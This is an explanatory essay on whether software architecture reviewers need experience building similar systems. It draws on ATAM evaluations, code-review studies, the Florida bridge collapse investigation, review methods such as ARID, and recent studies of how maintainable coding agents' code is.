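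Familiarity can still be a good reason to choose a framework. If a team of six knows one framework well and has four months to deliver a system, learning another would take up time it needs for the work. But this reason depends on who is on the team, and it may no longer hold when half of them leave. A reviewer who prefers the framework they have used for ten years should be able to say whether they are recommending it for the team's sake or their own. A reviewer who has used neither framework will have no favourite, but may have to ask others what each is like to work with.

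## What do outside reviewers find, and what do they miss?

The problems that outside reviewers report in an architecture come more often from decisions nobody made than from bad decisions. The main evidence is from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), the research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that developed ATAM. *Risk Themes Discovered Through Architecture Evaluations* (Bass, Nord and colleagues, 2006) analysed the final reports of 18 ATAM evaluations, dated 2000 to 2005. Twelve of the systems were for the US Department of Defense, two for another government agency and four for companies.

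### Decisions nobody made

At the end of an ATAM evaluation, the team groups the risks it found into risk themes, which summarise recurring problems. The 18 reports contained 99 themes. Two people independently sorted these into three types and agreed closely. The aircraft maker Boeing applied the same rules to 28 themes from its own ATAM evaluations.

| Type of risk theme | Example | SEI | Boeing |
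|---|---|---|---|
| Omission: the designers never made a decision or carried out an analysis | No overall architecture covers the applications and the framework they share | 57 | 16 |
| Commission: the designers made a decision that causes trouble | The chosen operating system cannot stop programs from interfering with one another's memory | 25 | 11 |
| Neither, or unclear | The system is growing more complex as new kinds of users join | 17 | 1 |

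Some teams did not know how fast their system had to be, or had never modelled its speed. Others had included nothing to keep the system available after a failure. Every theme about security concerned something the teams had left out.

Outside reviewers are well placed to notice what a design leaves out. Suppose a team describes its design for a bank's payment system but never mentions what happens when the other bank's confirmation fails to arrive. Each member may assume that a colleague has dealt with it, or they may have discussed it so often that they have forgotten they never settled it. An outside reviewer has only the description to go on, and so asks about it. The reviewer has to know that a payment system must handle missing confirmations, but doesn't have to know the best way to handle them.

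A bad decision is usually harder to criticise. To object to the operating system in the table, a reviewer must know what it lacks, realise that the developers will have to write the missing part themselves, and see that this may slow the system down. An engineer who has used that operating system would have a clear advantage.

Non-builders may therefore find omissions more easily than bad decisions, but these evaluations cannot show this because specialists carried them out. Each team had at least four members with different areas of expertise, and Bass and colleagues think members were likely to find risks in their own areas. Performance was one of the most common types of risk, perhaps because the teams often included performance experts. A team without a security expert might not notice that nobody has decided how nurses will prove who they are when they log in.

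The figures also count what evaluators reported, which may differ from what was wrong with the designs. If outsiders spot omissions more easily, omissions will dominate their reports even when half of the serious flaws are bad decisions. Part of the difference also comes from how the risk categories are defined, since one of the 15, "unrecognized needs", can contain only omissions. The systems were not typical either, because someone had judged each one large or complex enough to justify the cost of an SEI evaluation.

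Bass and colleagues also checked whether systems of the same type had similar risks, and found no sign that they did. The three aviation systems had only one of the 15 categories in common, and the four command-and-control systems had none. If this held more widely, an engineer who had built three hospital record systems would have less of an advantage in reviewing a fourth, because the earlier systems would be a poor guide to its problems. But the categories are very broad, so two record systems could both have performance risks for unrelated reasons, or could share a specific flaw that the evaluators put in different categories. With two to four systems of each type, the researchers could also have missed a real pattern.

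The same applies to their finding that an explicit performance goal did not predict performance risks. Such risks appeared in eight of the ten systems with that goal and five of the eight without it, but 18 cases are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

The most serious limitation is that the reports end with the evaluation, so they do not show which risks came true or which problems the evaluators missed. Bass and colleagues compared their categories with a published list of reasons why software projects fail and found many in common, such as badly defined requirements. This suggests that evaluators look for sensible kinds of problems, but not that any particular warning was correct. A risk that never came true isn't necessarily a false alarm, because the team may have fixed it after the evaluation.

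Researchers could study what reviewers miss by following each system for five years, listing its serious failures and expensive changes, and checking whether the evaluation report had mentioned the cause of each one. They could then compare teams with different kinds of reviewers.

### Outside review in companies

Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the US telephone company AT&T, made outside review routine early. Cusick (2013), in *Architecture and Production Readiness Reviews in Practice*, recalls a complex project there that ran into trouble. Managers called in an independent team from the central laboratories, which quickly found the problems and recommended solutions. AT&T described its review method in a book for staff, which stressed independent reviewers and fast results.

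Maranzano, Rozsypal and colleagues (2005) describe how these reviews developed at Bell Labs and its successor companies, including Avaya. They report that reviews find problems before they become expensive to fix, give senior managers information in time to act on it, and spread good practices between projects. These findings are the judgment of people who ran the reviews for years, but they had an interest in the method's success and no similar unreviewed projects for comparison.

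Reviewers may learn good practices too. Someone who reviews ten designs a year sees far more architectures than anyone could build in that time, but often doesn't find out how they turn out.

Cusick later set up reviews at a division of the information company Wolters Kluwer. The core reviewers were volunteers who had each successfully served as architect on at least two projects. They came from other projects and did not have to know the system under review. Specialists who knew the subject, the architecture or the daily operation of the system joined when the project needed them. The two-project rule shows that the company valued general building experience, but Cusick gives no comparison with reviewers who had never been architects, so we can't tell whether the rule was right.

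The company also held a separate review with the staff who would run the system. They looked at things like storage, network connections and the expected number of users, first while the team was analysing the problem and again before release. A team that failed the second review could not release its system. These staff may never have designed a system, but they have to respond when one fails, even at night.

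Staff added many of the questions on the company's checklists after problems in running systems, to catch the same problems next time. One is "Has the roll-back plan been tested?" A roll-back plan is a plan for returning to the old version if the new one fails. A reviewer who has never written software can ask this question and will understand that "no" is a bad answer. The checklist for architects also includes "Does the design have conceptual integrity?", which will not help that reviewer much, because answering it takes judgement the reviewer lacks.

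Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German institute that evaluates software for industrial customers, have published a larger record. *Mitigating the risk of software change in practice* (Knodel and Naab, 2014) covers more than 50 evaluations over a decade. The systems ranged from 10,000 to 10 million lines of code, and some were 30 years old (Naab, 2013, *All Architecture Evaluation is not the Same*).

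Naab reports that teams often spent too much effort on general styles and selecting technologies, and neglected to define the system's concrete parts. For example, a bank's team might spend three months choosing software to carry messages between services and never decide which service calculates refunds. These are omissions, like those the SEI found, although the evaluators came from a different organisation and used a different method. In both cases, outsiders may simply be better at noticing this type of problem.

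The evaluators often had no usable documents, so they had to reconstruct the architecture first. Naab warns that tools that reconstruct it automatically from the code often produce "nice but useless visualizations". A diagram with 3,000 connections may be accurate and still not show which connections are mistakes. Even after counting the connections that break the design's rules, somebody has to decide which ones do harm.

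Naab also admits that evaluations are often not fully objective and that some stakeholders try to influence how evaluators interpret the results. Development managers, senior executives and sometimes disappointed customers requested the evaluations. A disappointed customer may hope to hear that the architecture is bad, while the supplier hopes for the opposite. Outside reviewers aren't defending their own design, but they may still want to please whoever hired them.

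Reviewers' experience probably matters. Ralf Reussner, a professor of software design, writes in the foreword to Knodel and Naab (2016), *Pragmatic Evaluation of Software Architectures*, that informal evaluations depend considerably on the experience of the evaluation team. After the evaluations, some customers did nothing, while others went as far as stopping the project. Neither outcome shows whether the evaluators were right, since a customer may ignore good advice or stop a project that would have succeeded.

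Most organisations seem to have used outside reviewers much less than these did. Babar and Gorton (2009), in *Software Architecture Review*, found that practitioners mostly evaluated architectures informally, from experience, and rarely used reviewers independent of the project. They gave a questionnaire to 235 people, according to PNNL's *Survey Reveals the State of Software Architecture Review Practice in Organizations* (2009). The published successes therefore come from unusual organisations with enough skilled staff to lend some to other projects. A company with one experienced architect cannot copy Bell Labs, and whoever it brings in may know much less about its kind of system.

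Outside reviewers can also judge a design correctly but misjudge the people building it. In *Lessons Learned from Architecture Reviews* (2008), an engineer recalls presenting a design to an external reviewer early in their career. The reviewer approved the design but doubted that such a new engineer, working alone, could deliver it on time. The engineer did, though the doubt seemed reasonable in hindsight. A colleague who had watched the engineer work for a year would have had better evidence of what they could deliver.

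### Which reviewers find the most

Researchers know more about how reviewers perform on code and written requirements than on architecture, because they can count the defects reviewers find there. In 1998 Porter, Siy and colleagues published a study of code inspections at the telephone equipment maker Lucent. Differences among the reviewers, the programmers and the pieces of code explained much more of the variation in defects found than team size or the number of meetings did. The study did not establish what made some reviewers better. They might have known the system, built more systems elsewhere or read more carefully.

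Bosu, Greiler and Bird studied familiarity more directly in 2015, using 1.5 million review comments from five Microsoft projects. The share of a reviewer's comments that were useful rose sharply during their first year at Microsoft, then levelled off. Reviewers also made more useful comments on files they had worked with before. The new employees will have included experienced programmers, so the rise suggests that experience elsewhere does not fully replace knowledge of the company's own code. However, the researchers counted comments as useful mainly when they led to changes, and many of those changes were small. Programmers may also accept suggestions more readily from established colleagues than from new ones.

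The clearest evidence separating familiarity with a file from general reviewing experience comes from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared 516 reviews in which someone caught a security defect with 374 in which the reviewers approved a change that contained one. Reviewers who had done a larger share of a file's earlier reviews were more likely to catch the defect (odds ratio 1.83, where 1 means no difference). Reviewers who had done more reviews across the whole project were slightly less likely to catch it. The share of a file's lines that a person had written made no statistically significant difference.

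In this study, knowing the particular file helped, while having written it may not have. The result for total experience may have other causes. Paul and colleagues suggest that people who review a lot become tired or hurry. Experienced reviewers may also receive the hardest changes. The measure of experience covered only work on Chromium OS, so it does not show whether building other operating systems would have helped. The number of changes a reviewer had written was so closely related to the number they had reviewed that the researchers kept only one of the two, so the study cannot separate the effect of writing code from that of reviewing it.

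The types of defects that reviewers missed are just as relevant to architecture.

| Type of security defect | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a ready-made function known to be unsafe | 53 | 0 |
| Failing to release memory or another resource after use | 71 | 4 |
| Failing to check what users type in | 9 | 72 |
| Letting people do things they should not have permission to do | 8 | 58 |
| Failing to check that data is genuine | 0 | 13 |

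Reviewers were good at catching defects visible in a few lines of code, but bad at catching those that required running the program or understanding how several parts worked together. They also missed more defects when a change affected more directories. Architectural flaws usually involve many parts, so reviewers who look at one change at a time will probably miss many of them, even if they know the code well. The exact percentages mean less, because the researchers found the caught defects by searching reviewers' comments and the missed ones by searching reports of later problems.

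It is less certain that any of this reduces the number of defects that reach users. In *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) repeated a well-known study of Qt, a toolkit for building programs, and applied its method to the Chrome browser. They measured reviewers' familiarity by how often each had earlier written or reviewed changes to the same part of the system. Neither this nor the other measures of review reliably explained how many defects appeared after release, and models that left them out fitted the data as well or better. The size of a component, its earlier defects and who had written it were more informative.

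Familiar reviewers may still be useful. Companies may give troublesome components to their best reviewers, so good reviewing and high numbers of defects would occur together. Even so, an organisation should not assume its system is safe just because experienced people approved every change.

In 2008 Carver, Nagappan and Page reported an experiment in which more than 70 professionals at Microsoft looked for defects in a requirements document. Those with degrees in subjects unrelated to computer science found significantly more defects than the computer science graduates. Neither industrial experience nor a higher degree made a significant difference.

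None of the participants had written the document, so the researchers were measuring background knowledge and general experience. Computer science graduates may have filled in missing details from their technical knowledge without realizing it, while the others noticed the gaps. If a document requires a system to "save the record", a programmer may picture the usual way of doing it, and someone else may ask what happens if two nurses save the same record at once. But Microsoft may have hired people without computing degrees only if they were exceptionally able or careful. A requirements document is also written mostly in ordinary language, so the result may not apply to a diagram of servers and databases. The participants all worked in the software industry, and many of those without computing degrees may still have built systems.

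These studies offer better evidence that reviewers benefit from familiarity with a system than from having written it or from general building experience. Outside reviewers are therefore at a disadvantage, since they usually start with neither familiarity nor authorship. An organisation could reduce this disadvantage by using the same outside reviewer repeatedly. Someone who reviews a hospital's record system every six months will gradually get to know it. After several years, though, they may have approved so many of its design decisions that they are reluctant to criticise them.

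### Why safety rules exclude the author

When a mistake could kill people, someone other than the author usually has to check the work. DO-178C, the standard that aviation authorities accept for aircraft software, requires this for many of its checks. For software whose failure could cause a crash, someone other than the developer must check that the architecture is compatible with the requirements. Under this rule alone, the checker can be a close colleague of the developer and may or may not have built similar software.

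Psychologists have shown that people judge their own arguments more critically when they think someone else wrote them, which is one reason for such rules. In an experiment that Trouche, Johansson and colleagues published in 2016, people solved reasoning problems and gave arguments for their answers. They then evaluated answers and arguments that supposedly came from other participants, but one of the arguments was their own. Among those who did not notice, more than half rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to do so if their original answer had been wrong.

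These people had the same knowledge and ability on both occasions, but they were more critical when they believed the argument was somebody else's. An experienced architect could therefore be good at reviewing designs and still be a poor judge of their own. The experiment used short puzzles, whereas architects spend months on a design, which gives them more chances to find mistakes but also more reason to defend it.

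In 1993 the psychologists Daneman and Stainton found that students detected fewer errors in their own essays than in other people's, probably because they knew the text too well. Similarly, the designer of a record system may not notice that a diagram lacks a backup server because they remember meaning to add one.

An outside reviewer can make the same mistakes as the system's designer. In 1986 Knight and Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote a program to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if the errors had been unrelated. A reviewer with the same training as the designer may find the same wrong answer natural. This is a reason to include some reviewers with a different background, such as the operations staff at Wolters Kluwer.

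Independent reviewers lack the designer's knowledge of the system. The Wolters Kluwer reviews handled this sensibly by having the designer present the design and answer questions chosen by people from other projects. In Naur's terms, the reviewers could draw on the designer's theory of the program without being responsible for it.

Some rules require more than that the reviewer be someone other than the developer. IEEE 1012, a standard for checking systems and software, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. Technically independent checkers form their own view of the problem, managerially independent ones decide what to examine, and financially independent ones have a budget the developers do not control. A bridge in Florida shows why managerial and financial independence matter.

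### The bridge at Florida International University

In March 2018, a partly built pedestrian bridge at Florida International University in Miami collapsed onto an eight-lane road. The collapse killed one worker and five people in vehicles and injured ten others. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida, March 15, 2018* (2019), gives an unusually detailed account of a design review that failed.

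The bridge was a concrete truss, a frame in which diagonal and vertical members connect a walkway to the canopy above it. The critical joint, or node, was where one diagonal and one vertical member met the walkway. The diagonal pushed sideways against this joint, so the joint needed enough steel to stop it from sliding. FIGG, the firm that designed the bridge, had miscalculated both the load on the joint and the load it could bear. Cracks appeared there in the days before the collapse. FIGG decided to retighten steel rods in the diagonal, which increased the sideways push, and the joint gave way.

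Florida's transport department required an independent firm to check the design of complex bridges like this one. The review was supposed to be thorough and to use different programs and methods from the designer's. FIGG had planned to give the review to engineers in another of its own offices who had not designed the bridge. In June 2016 the department told FIGG that it needed an outside firm, a cost that FIGG had not included in its price.

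FIGG asked for bids on the review, and the engineering firm Louis Berger offered to do it for $110,000. Two competitors asked for $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger told FIGG that its price covered a very thorough review and that a lower fee might buy less effort. It then accepted $61,000 and agreed to finish in seven weeks instead of ten. Both firms confirmed in writing that the scope of the work had not changed.

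In practice, Louis Berger did less than the rules required. It built its own computer model of the whole bridge and calculated the forces in the members, but left out two things:

- It did not analyse the nodes, including the one that failed.
- It modelled only the finished bridge, without the stages of construction, and the bridge collapsed during construction.

The engineer who did the review told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints but that the budget and time for it "was not agreed upon with the designer". He also said the stages of construction were outside the scope. Investigators found that the applicable guidelines required the review to cover them, and found no evidence that anyone had changed the contract. Louis Berger nevertheless certified that the plans complied with the requirements.

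The firm also lacked the qualification for this type of work. Florida required at least three engineers with five years' experience each in designing complex concrete bridges. Louis Berger applied in 2013, but the department turned it down because its engineers' records did not show that experience. However, the department's website mistakenly listed the firm as qualified. When FIGG asked whether it was qualified, Louis Berger said yes and pointed to the website.

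The NTSB concluded that FIGG's calculation errors were the probable cause of the collapse and that the inadequate review contributed to it. The narrowest explanation for the reviewer's failure is the scope of the review. Louis Berger calculated forces elsewhere in the bridge, and those calculations could not reveal the error in the joint, no matter how many bridges the engineer had designed.

A lack of time and money may explain why the firm left the joints out of its review. The reduced fee and schedule support this explanation, but most of the evidence comes from the firm itself after the collapse, when it had a reason to blame its budget rather than admit incompetence. A small budget would also explain only why the firm did less work, not why it certified the design anyway.

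It isn't clear that inexperience was why the review missed the error. If the engineer did suggest checking the joints, he knew where to look. An engineer who had designed several such bridges might have better understood the danger of leaving them out, and refused to sign. But we can't tell whether Louis Berger would have found the error if it had done the missing analysis. FIGG specialised in bridges and still made the error, and its chief engineer on the project failed to recognise what the cracks meant. To separate the effect of inexperience from that of the limited review, researchers could give the original plans to qualified and unqualified engineers, and ask some in each group for a full review and others for a seven-week review without the joints. Both groups would almost certainly miss the error if they didn't check the joints.

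Software reviews can have the same gaps. Suppose a hospital hires a reviewer to examine the finished design of its new record system. The reviewer checks each service and finds nothing wrong, but nobody has asked for an analysis of the six months when staff will use both the old and new systems. If a nurse changes a dose in one system and the change never reaches the other, a patient may receive the wrong amount. Most experienced engineers would know that this transition is dangerous, but whether they examined it would still depend on what the hospital had agreed to pay for.

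The arrangement also gave FIGG too much control over its reviewer. Louis Berger was a separate company with its own model, so it had a good deal of technical independence. But FIGG chose it, negotiated its fee and set its deadline. The building contractor eventually paid the fee, but Louis Berger still had to satisfy FIGG to get the work. The transport department could have chosen the reviewer itself, or at least approved the scope and fee together.

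In *Florida International University Pedestrian Bridge Collapse*, a committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers later stressed the importance of defining complex roles and responsibilities. One simple way to define them is to make reviewers list what they have not checked. If Louis Berger had stated on its certificate that it had not analysed the joints or construction stages, an official with no bridge design experience could have asked who had.

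## How can a reviewer test a design without having built one like it?

The engineer who checked the Florida bridge never analysed the joint that gave way. Software reviewers can overlook the weak part of a design just as easily, and engineers have developed several methods to make this less likely. These methods give reviewers some of the knowledge that builders get from experience, but reviewers must already know some things to use them.

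### Questions that make reviewers use the design

*Active Design Reviews* (Parnas and Weiss, 1985) describes how a conventional review went. The designers sent out a mass of documents three or four weeks before a large meeting, where they explained the design and took questions. Many reviewers were administrators with no training in software development, and they often had time to read very little. Reviewers who had not understood the design could avoid embarrassment by saying nothing. Nobody was responsible for a particular part, so everyone might skim the design without anyone studying any of it closely.

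In an active design review, the designers question the reviewers. Parnas and Weiss ask which assumptions show that programmers can write a function as described, so the reviewer has to find those assumptions. If they asked whether a particular assumption justifies the function, the reviewer could say yes without reading the document. Some questions may require the reviewer to write a short program that uses the design. The designers then discuss the answers with one reviewer or a few at a time, and may ask them to defend what they wrote.

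The US Naval Research Laboratory used the method while redeveloping the flight software of the Navy's A-7E aircraft. One part of the software handled the devices connected to the aircraft's computer. The designers wanted the Navy to be able to replace a device without rewriting everything else, so they listed what the rest of the software could assume about each one. They divided this part into 23 sections, which reviewers examined separately. Parnas and Weiss describe four types of review:

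| What the reviewer checked | Who was suitable |
|---|---|
| Whether the assumptions would hold for any device likely to replace the current one | An expert on such devices, who did not have to be a programmer |
| Whether the assumptions included everything other programs needed to use the device well | Someone who had programmed this type of device |
| Whether the functions were consistent with the assumptions | A logical person who had programmed aircraft software, but not necessarily for these devices |
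| Whether other programs could meet all their requirements using only the functions provided | Someone who had programmed this type of device |

Two of the four reviews therefore needed someone who had built something closely related. But a person who bought such devices for the Navy could do the first review, and Parnas and Weiss thought that not knowing the devices might even help with the consistency check. A reviewer who knows how a device behaves may fill in a missing assumption without noticing that it is missing. This may also be why computer science graduates found fewer defects in the Microsoft experiment.

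For example, one function reported whether the flight software was in a particular mode. The designers had stated that other programs could treat mode changes as instantaneous. If they had left this out, a reviewer comparing the function with the list should have asked what it would report halfway through a change. Asking this takes careful reading more than knowledge of aircraft.

A weakness of the method is that the designers write the questions. If they have never considered what happens when a device sends invalid data, they are unlikely to ask a reviewer about it. Parnas and Weiss therefore also had a few people review the design as a whole. They say they found many more errors this way than a conventional review would have. This is plausible, but they were assessing their own method and do not say how many errors either kind of review found.

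### Writing code before the design is finished

Active design reviews need detailed documents, which many designs lack when a review would be most useful. *Active Reviews for Intermediate Designs* (Clements, 2000) describes a method for such cases, called ARID. The first client was a software architect at Caterpillar who had designed a set of services to protect other programs from changes in the hardware that supplied their data. He wanted to know whether the programmers who would depend on these services could use them. The services had names and a rough description, but he had not yet written down details such as what would happen if a program called one at the wrong moment.

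The method has nine steps:

1. The designer and a facilitator choose reviewers from among the people who will use the design.
2. The designer prepares a presentation with worked examples.
3. The designer and facilitator write some sample scenarios.
4. They prepare the handouts and arrange the meeting.
5. The facilitator explains the method to the reviewers.
6. The designer presents the design. Reviewers may ask what something means, but not why the designer chose it.
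7. The reviewers propose scenarios and vote on which matter most.
8. Starting with the most popular scenario, the reviewers jointly write code, or an informal outline of code called pseudo-code, that uses the design to solve the problem.
9. The facilitator goes through the problems they found and asks what they thought of the exercise.

The designer has to stay silent during the eighth step unless the reviewers get stuck or go badly wrong. Whenever the designer has to help, someone records where and why, because other programmers will probably have trouble at the same point.

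Twelve reviewers took part in the pilot, which lasted a day and a half. They eliminated five of the 20 scenarios as duplicates. The most popular one concerned a machine that calculated a value from two measurements. The reviewers had to write code for that machine, then work out what would change on one with a sensor that measured the value directly. This took about three hours. The design passed, though the group listed about two dozen issues. Only a few were discrepancies in the design, and most were about the organisation's procedures for using it.

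During the review, ARID reviewers build something small that depends on the system, so they find out for themselves where it is awkward. Like Plato's flute-player, who could judge a flute by playing it, they can judge a design by using it, even when it exists only on paper. The exercise might also have helped in Naur's compiler case by showing the original authors which facilities their readers overlooked.

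However, the pilot is a single case without a comparison group, and Clements says the quality of any review depends on the reviewers' expertise. The method also tests only whether programmers can use a design, and a usable design can still be slow or lose data when a server fails.

A nurse could propose scenarios for a hospital's record system but probably couldn't help write the code. A games programmer could write pseudo-code for a bank's payment system and would soon notice if the design had no way to issue a refund. But the programmer might assume that the other bank always replies, and then the exercise would not expose the design's failure to handle missing replies.

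### From business goals to trade-off points

ATAM applies to a whole architecture. The version in *ATAM* (Kazman, Klein and Clements, 2000) also has nine steps. After the evaluators explain the method, the project manager presents the business goals and the architect presents the design. The architect then names the design's main approaches, such as keeping a spare copy of each server.

In the fifth step, the evaluators work with the architect, the manager and the customer's representatives to turn the goals into scenarios. A good scenario includes an event, the circumstances and a measurable response. For example, a remote user requests a database report at the busiest time of day and receives it within five seconds. The group rates the importance and difficulty of each scenario as high, medium or low. Some scenarios describe ordinary use, and others describe expected growth, such as a database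 that doubles in size. A few describe extreme events, such as losing half the servers, to find where the design stops working.

The evaluators then ask the architect how the design handles the highest-ranked scenarios, using lists of questions about each quality attribute. They may ask how the system detects a failure, how long it takes to switch to a spare, or how many parts a programmer would have to alter if a shared type of data changed. A non-builder can ask these questions too, and would recognise "we haven't decided" as a worrying answer, though a confident but wrong answer is harder to judge.

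The evaluators look in particular for sensitivity points and trade-off points. A sensitivity point is a property of the design that strongly affects a quality attribute. For example, the strength of a system's encryption affects how well it keeps messages secret. If a property strongly affects more than one attribute, it is also a trade-off point. Stronger encryption usually takes longer to process, so it may make the system too slow. Kazman and colleagues say that evaluators often recognise sensitivity points either from earlier experience or from a basic understanding of the attribute. A reviewer who hasn't built a similar system can at least gain that understanding by studying.

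Next, a larger group of stakeholders proposes further scenarios and votes on them. The evaluators analyse the most popular ones in the same way and report the risks. They also record decisions that look sound, along with the assumptions behind them. For instance, a one-second deadline may be safe as long as messages arrive no more than once a second. A later reviewer who could not have done the original analysis can still notice that this assumption no longer holds because messages now arrive ten times a second.

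### A worked comparison of three designs

In 1998, Kazman and colleagues published a comparison of three designs for a system that sends furnace temperatures to operators, and it shows how much a reviewer can learn from simple arithmetic. Sixteen operators' computers, called clients, each receive the temperature of one furnace. In the simplest design, one server measures the temperatures and sends them over a network. The second design has two servers, each of which normally handles eight clients but handles all sixteen if the other fails. The third has one server, but each client has an "intelligent cache" that stores recent temperatures and estimates new ones if the server stops sending them.

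The analysis assumes the server needs 10 milliseconds to take a request from its queue and 160 to obtain a temperature, and a message takes 1,200 milliseconds to cross the network. When an operator changes how often a furnace reports, a message travels to the server and a reading travels back. This takes 1,200 + 10 + 160 + 1,200 = 2,570 milliseconds. If all 16 clients do this at once and the server handles them one at a time, the last client waits 16 × 2,570 milliseconds, or about 41 seconds. With two servers, the last client in each group of eight waits about 21 seconds.

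For regular reports, the client does not have to send a message first. The published figures allow 160 + 1,200 = 1,360 milliseconds per report, apparently leaving out the 10 milliseconds in the queue. If all 16 reports are due together, the first takes 1.36 seconds and the last takes 16 × 1.36 = 21.76 seconds. The difference, called jitter, is 20.4 seconds. Kazman and colleagues limit jitter to 20 seconds for furnaces that report every ten seconds, so the single server narrowly fails.

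| | One server | Two servers | One server with caches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest wait after a change request | 41.1 seconds | 20.6 seconds | 41.1 seconds |
| Average delay of a regular report | 5.1 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 5.2 seconds |
| Jitter | 20.4 seconds | 9.5 seconds | Below 20.4 seconds |
| Downtime a year, if each repair takes 12 hours | 279 hours | 17.7 hours | 277 hours |
| Downtime a year, if each repair takes 10 minutes | 4 hours | 13 seconds | 2.7 hours |

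The downtime figures assume that each server fails 24 times a year.

The finding that the single server misses the jitter limit depends on the assumed network speed. If a message took 1,170 milliseconds instead of 1,200, jitter would fall just below 20 seconds. *Steps in an Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method* (Barbacci, Carriere and colleagues, 1998), a companion report on a similar system, assumes only 120 milliseconds. At that speed, the single server's jitter would be about four seconds. By timing messages on the real network, a reviewer who has never built such a system can determine whether the single server would meet the limit.

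Barbacci and colleagues also make a more basic check: whether a server can finish one batch of reports before the next is due. If it can't, it will never catch up. Kazman and colleagues do not apply this check to their own figures. If every furnace reports every ten seconds, a single server gets almost 22 seconds of work every ten seconds, and two servers get nearly 11 seconds each. So none of the three designs could keep up at the fastest rate, and the delays would grow well beyond those in the table. With a network time of 120 milliseconds, even one server would have less than five seconds of work every ten seconds. A reviewer needs only multiplication to find this problem, but has to think of checking for it.

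The availability figures depend on assumptions too. Twenty-four repairs of 12 hours each would take 288 hours. The calculated downtime for one server is slightly lower, 279 hours or about 3.2% of the year, because a server that is already down cannot fail again. If the two servers failed independently and each had its own repairer, both would be down for 3.2% of 3.2% of the year, or about nine hours. The published figure is about twice as high because the researchers assumed a single repairer who repairs one server at a time.

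Kazman and colleagues allow at most 60 minutes of downtime a year, and even the design with two servers exceeds that limit if each server has 24 serious hardware faults a year. But Barbacci and colleagues assume only one or two such faults a year. With two, their formula gives about eight minutes of downtime. By the same formula, the design first exceeds the limit at six faults a year. An engineer who had run servers might immediately doubt that a power supply would burn out twice a month. A reviewer without that experience could check the company's repair records.

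The problem is more serious if the servers do not fail independently. Suppose both get their electricity through the same unit, which takes 12 hours to replace if it fails. A single failure would cause 12 times the permitted annual downtime, and the formula would not predict this. The analysis also covers only the servers. Barbacci and colleagues acknowledge that a more realistic one would include the network and the clients.

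Kazman and colleagues warn readers not to believe their numbers, only the trends. That is reasonable for comparing one server with two, since two are better at any failure rate if failures are independent. But a reviewer cannot tell from a trend whether a design meets a fixed limit, and the advantage of two servers would largely disappear if most failures affected both.

The researchers then considered security. If clients can switch between servers, an intruder has a better chance of getting them to switch to a fake one that sends false temperatures. The number of servers is therefore a trade-off point, because adding a server improves performance and availability but makes the system less secure and more expensive.

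The security calculation relies heavily on guesses. For one type of attack, the researchers assumed that an intruder could attempt 0.05 attacks a minute for an hour before being caught. They also assumed a 75% chance of breaking a client's connection and a 90% chance of then impersonating the server. Multiplying these gives about two successful attacks in that hour. They calculated that if the cache also warned operators about implausible temperatures, the expected number would fall to 0.17. The whole improvement comes from assuming that operators would then stop an intruder within five minutes instead of 60. A reviewer could test this by sending operators false temperatures in a drill and timing their response.

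Reviewers can also compare the assumptions that different specialists make. Barbacci and colleagues noticed that their security analysis assumed ten server failures a year, while their availability analysis assumed up to two hardware failures and 24 software failures. A reviewer who had not built the system could find such an inconsistency by comparing the two lists of assumptions, but would need evidence about the servers to decide which figure was right.

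### Tests that show consequences early

Kazman and colleagues recommend using calculations like these to decide what to prototype. A prototype is one way to see some of a design's consequences before they affect users.

| Test | What it can show | What the reviewer has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype: engineers build a rough version of one part | Whether an uncertain idea works | Which part is uncertain |
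| Load test: engineers send the system heavy traffic | When it becomes too slow or stops | How much traffic to expect, and of what kind |
| Fault injection: engineers cause a failure on purpose | Whether the system recovers | Which failures to cause |
| Trial change: a programmer makes a change that users may want later | How much of the system has to change | Which changes are likely |

These tests can make up for a lot of missing experience. A reviewer may not see from a diagram that a hospital's three servers all depend on one database, but the dependency is obvious if an engineer disconnects the database in a test copy of the system and all three stop working. If the hospital is about to merge with another, engineers can simulate 2,000 people logging in on a Monday morning to see whether the system can handle the load.

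A test supports conclusions only about conditions similar to those in the test. Collins made this point about the LIGO prototype, which lacked an arrangement that the full-size detectors needed. A hospital's load test would be misleading if all 2,000 simulated users opened the same patient's record, because the database might keep that record in fast memory.

Trial changes are especially useful because ease of change is hard to calculate. *Needle in the Repo* (2026) gives a small example in which coding agents have to extend, in three steps, a function that adds two numbers so that it handles more types of number. An agent can write a separate copy of the function for each type. This works, but every new type then requires another copy. A more general function would avoid this. A reviewer who only ran the program after the first step might think the two designs equally good, but the later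 steps would make the difference obvious.

Researchers have also used trial changes to compare code written by people with code written by agents. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed the contents of some functions from existing programs and had agents rewrite them. They kept only the rewrites that passed tests of the existing behaviour. An agent then attempted the same further change on both the human version and the rewrite.

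In 12 of 16 comparisons, covering four models and four sets of tasks, the agents succeeded less often when they built on agents' code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. In the other four, they did equally well or better. Common measures of code quality, such as the number of paths through a function, mostly did not explain the gaps. Small differences in how the code checked its input and handled errors were better predictors. This supports using trial changes in reviews, because a reviewer who relied on the common measures would have missed much of what made later work harder.

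A trial change can fail for reasons other than bad structure. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, tested agents on 100 sequences of three real changes to Python programs. The agents attempted each later change twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier work and once from their own. Their success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own work. The gap disappeared when the starting code passed all the earlier tests and did not already include the next change. Existing faults seem to have caused most of the difficulty, so a reviewer should run the old tests before blaming the design.

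The two studies' findings do not fully agree, since Patel and colleagues found a gap even though the rewritten code had passed its tests. Those tests may have missed some of the differences in checking input and handling errors, which could explain the disagreement. The studies also used different models and tasks. Neither provides much evidence about architecture. The typical change in Pan and colleagues' study affected one file and 17 lines, whereas replacing a framework can affect most of a program. A reviewer interested in architecture should choose a change that affects several parts of the system, such as adding payment in instalments to a bank's payment system.

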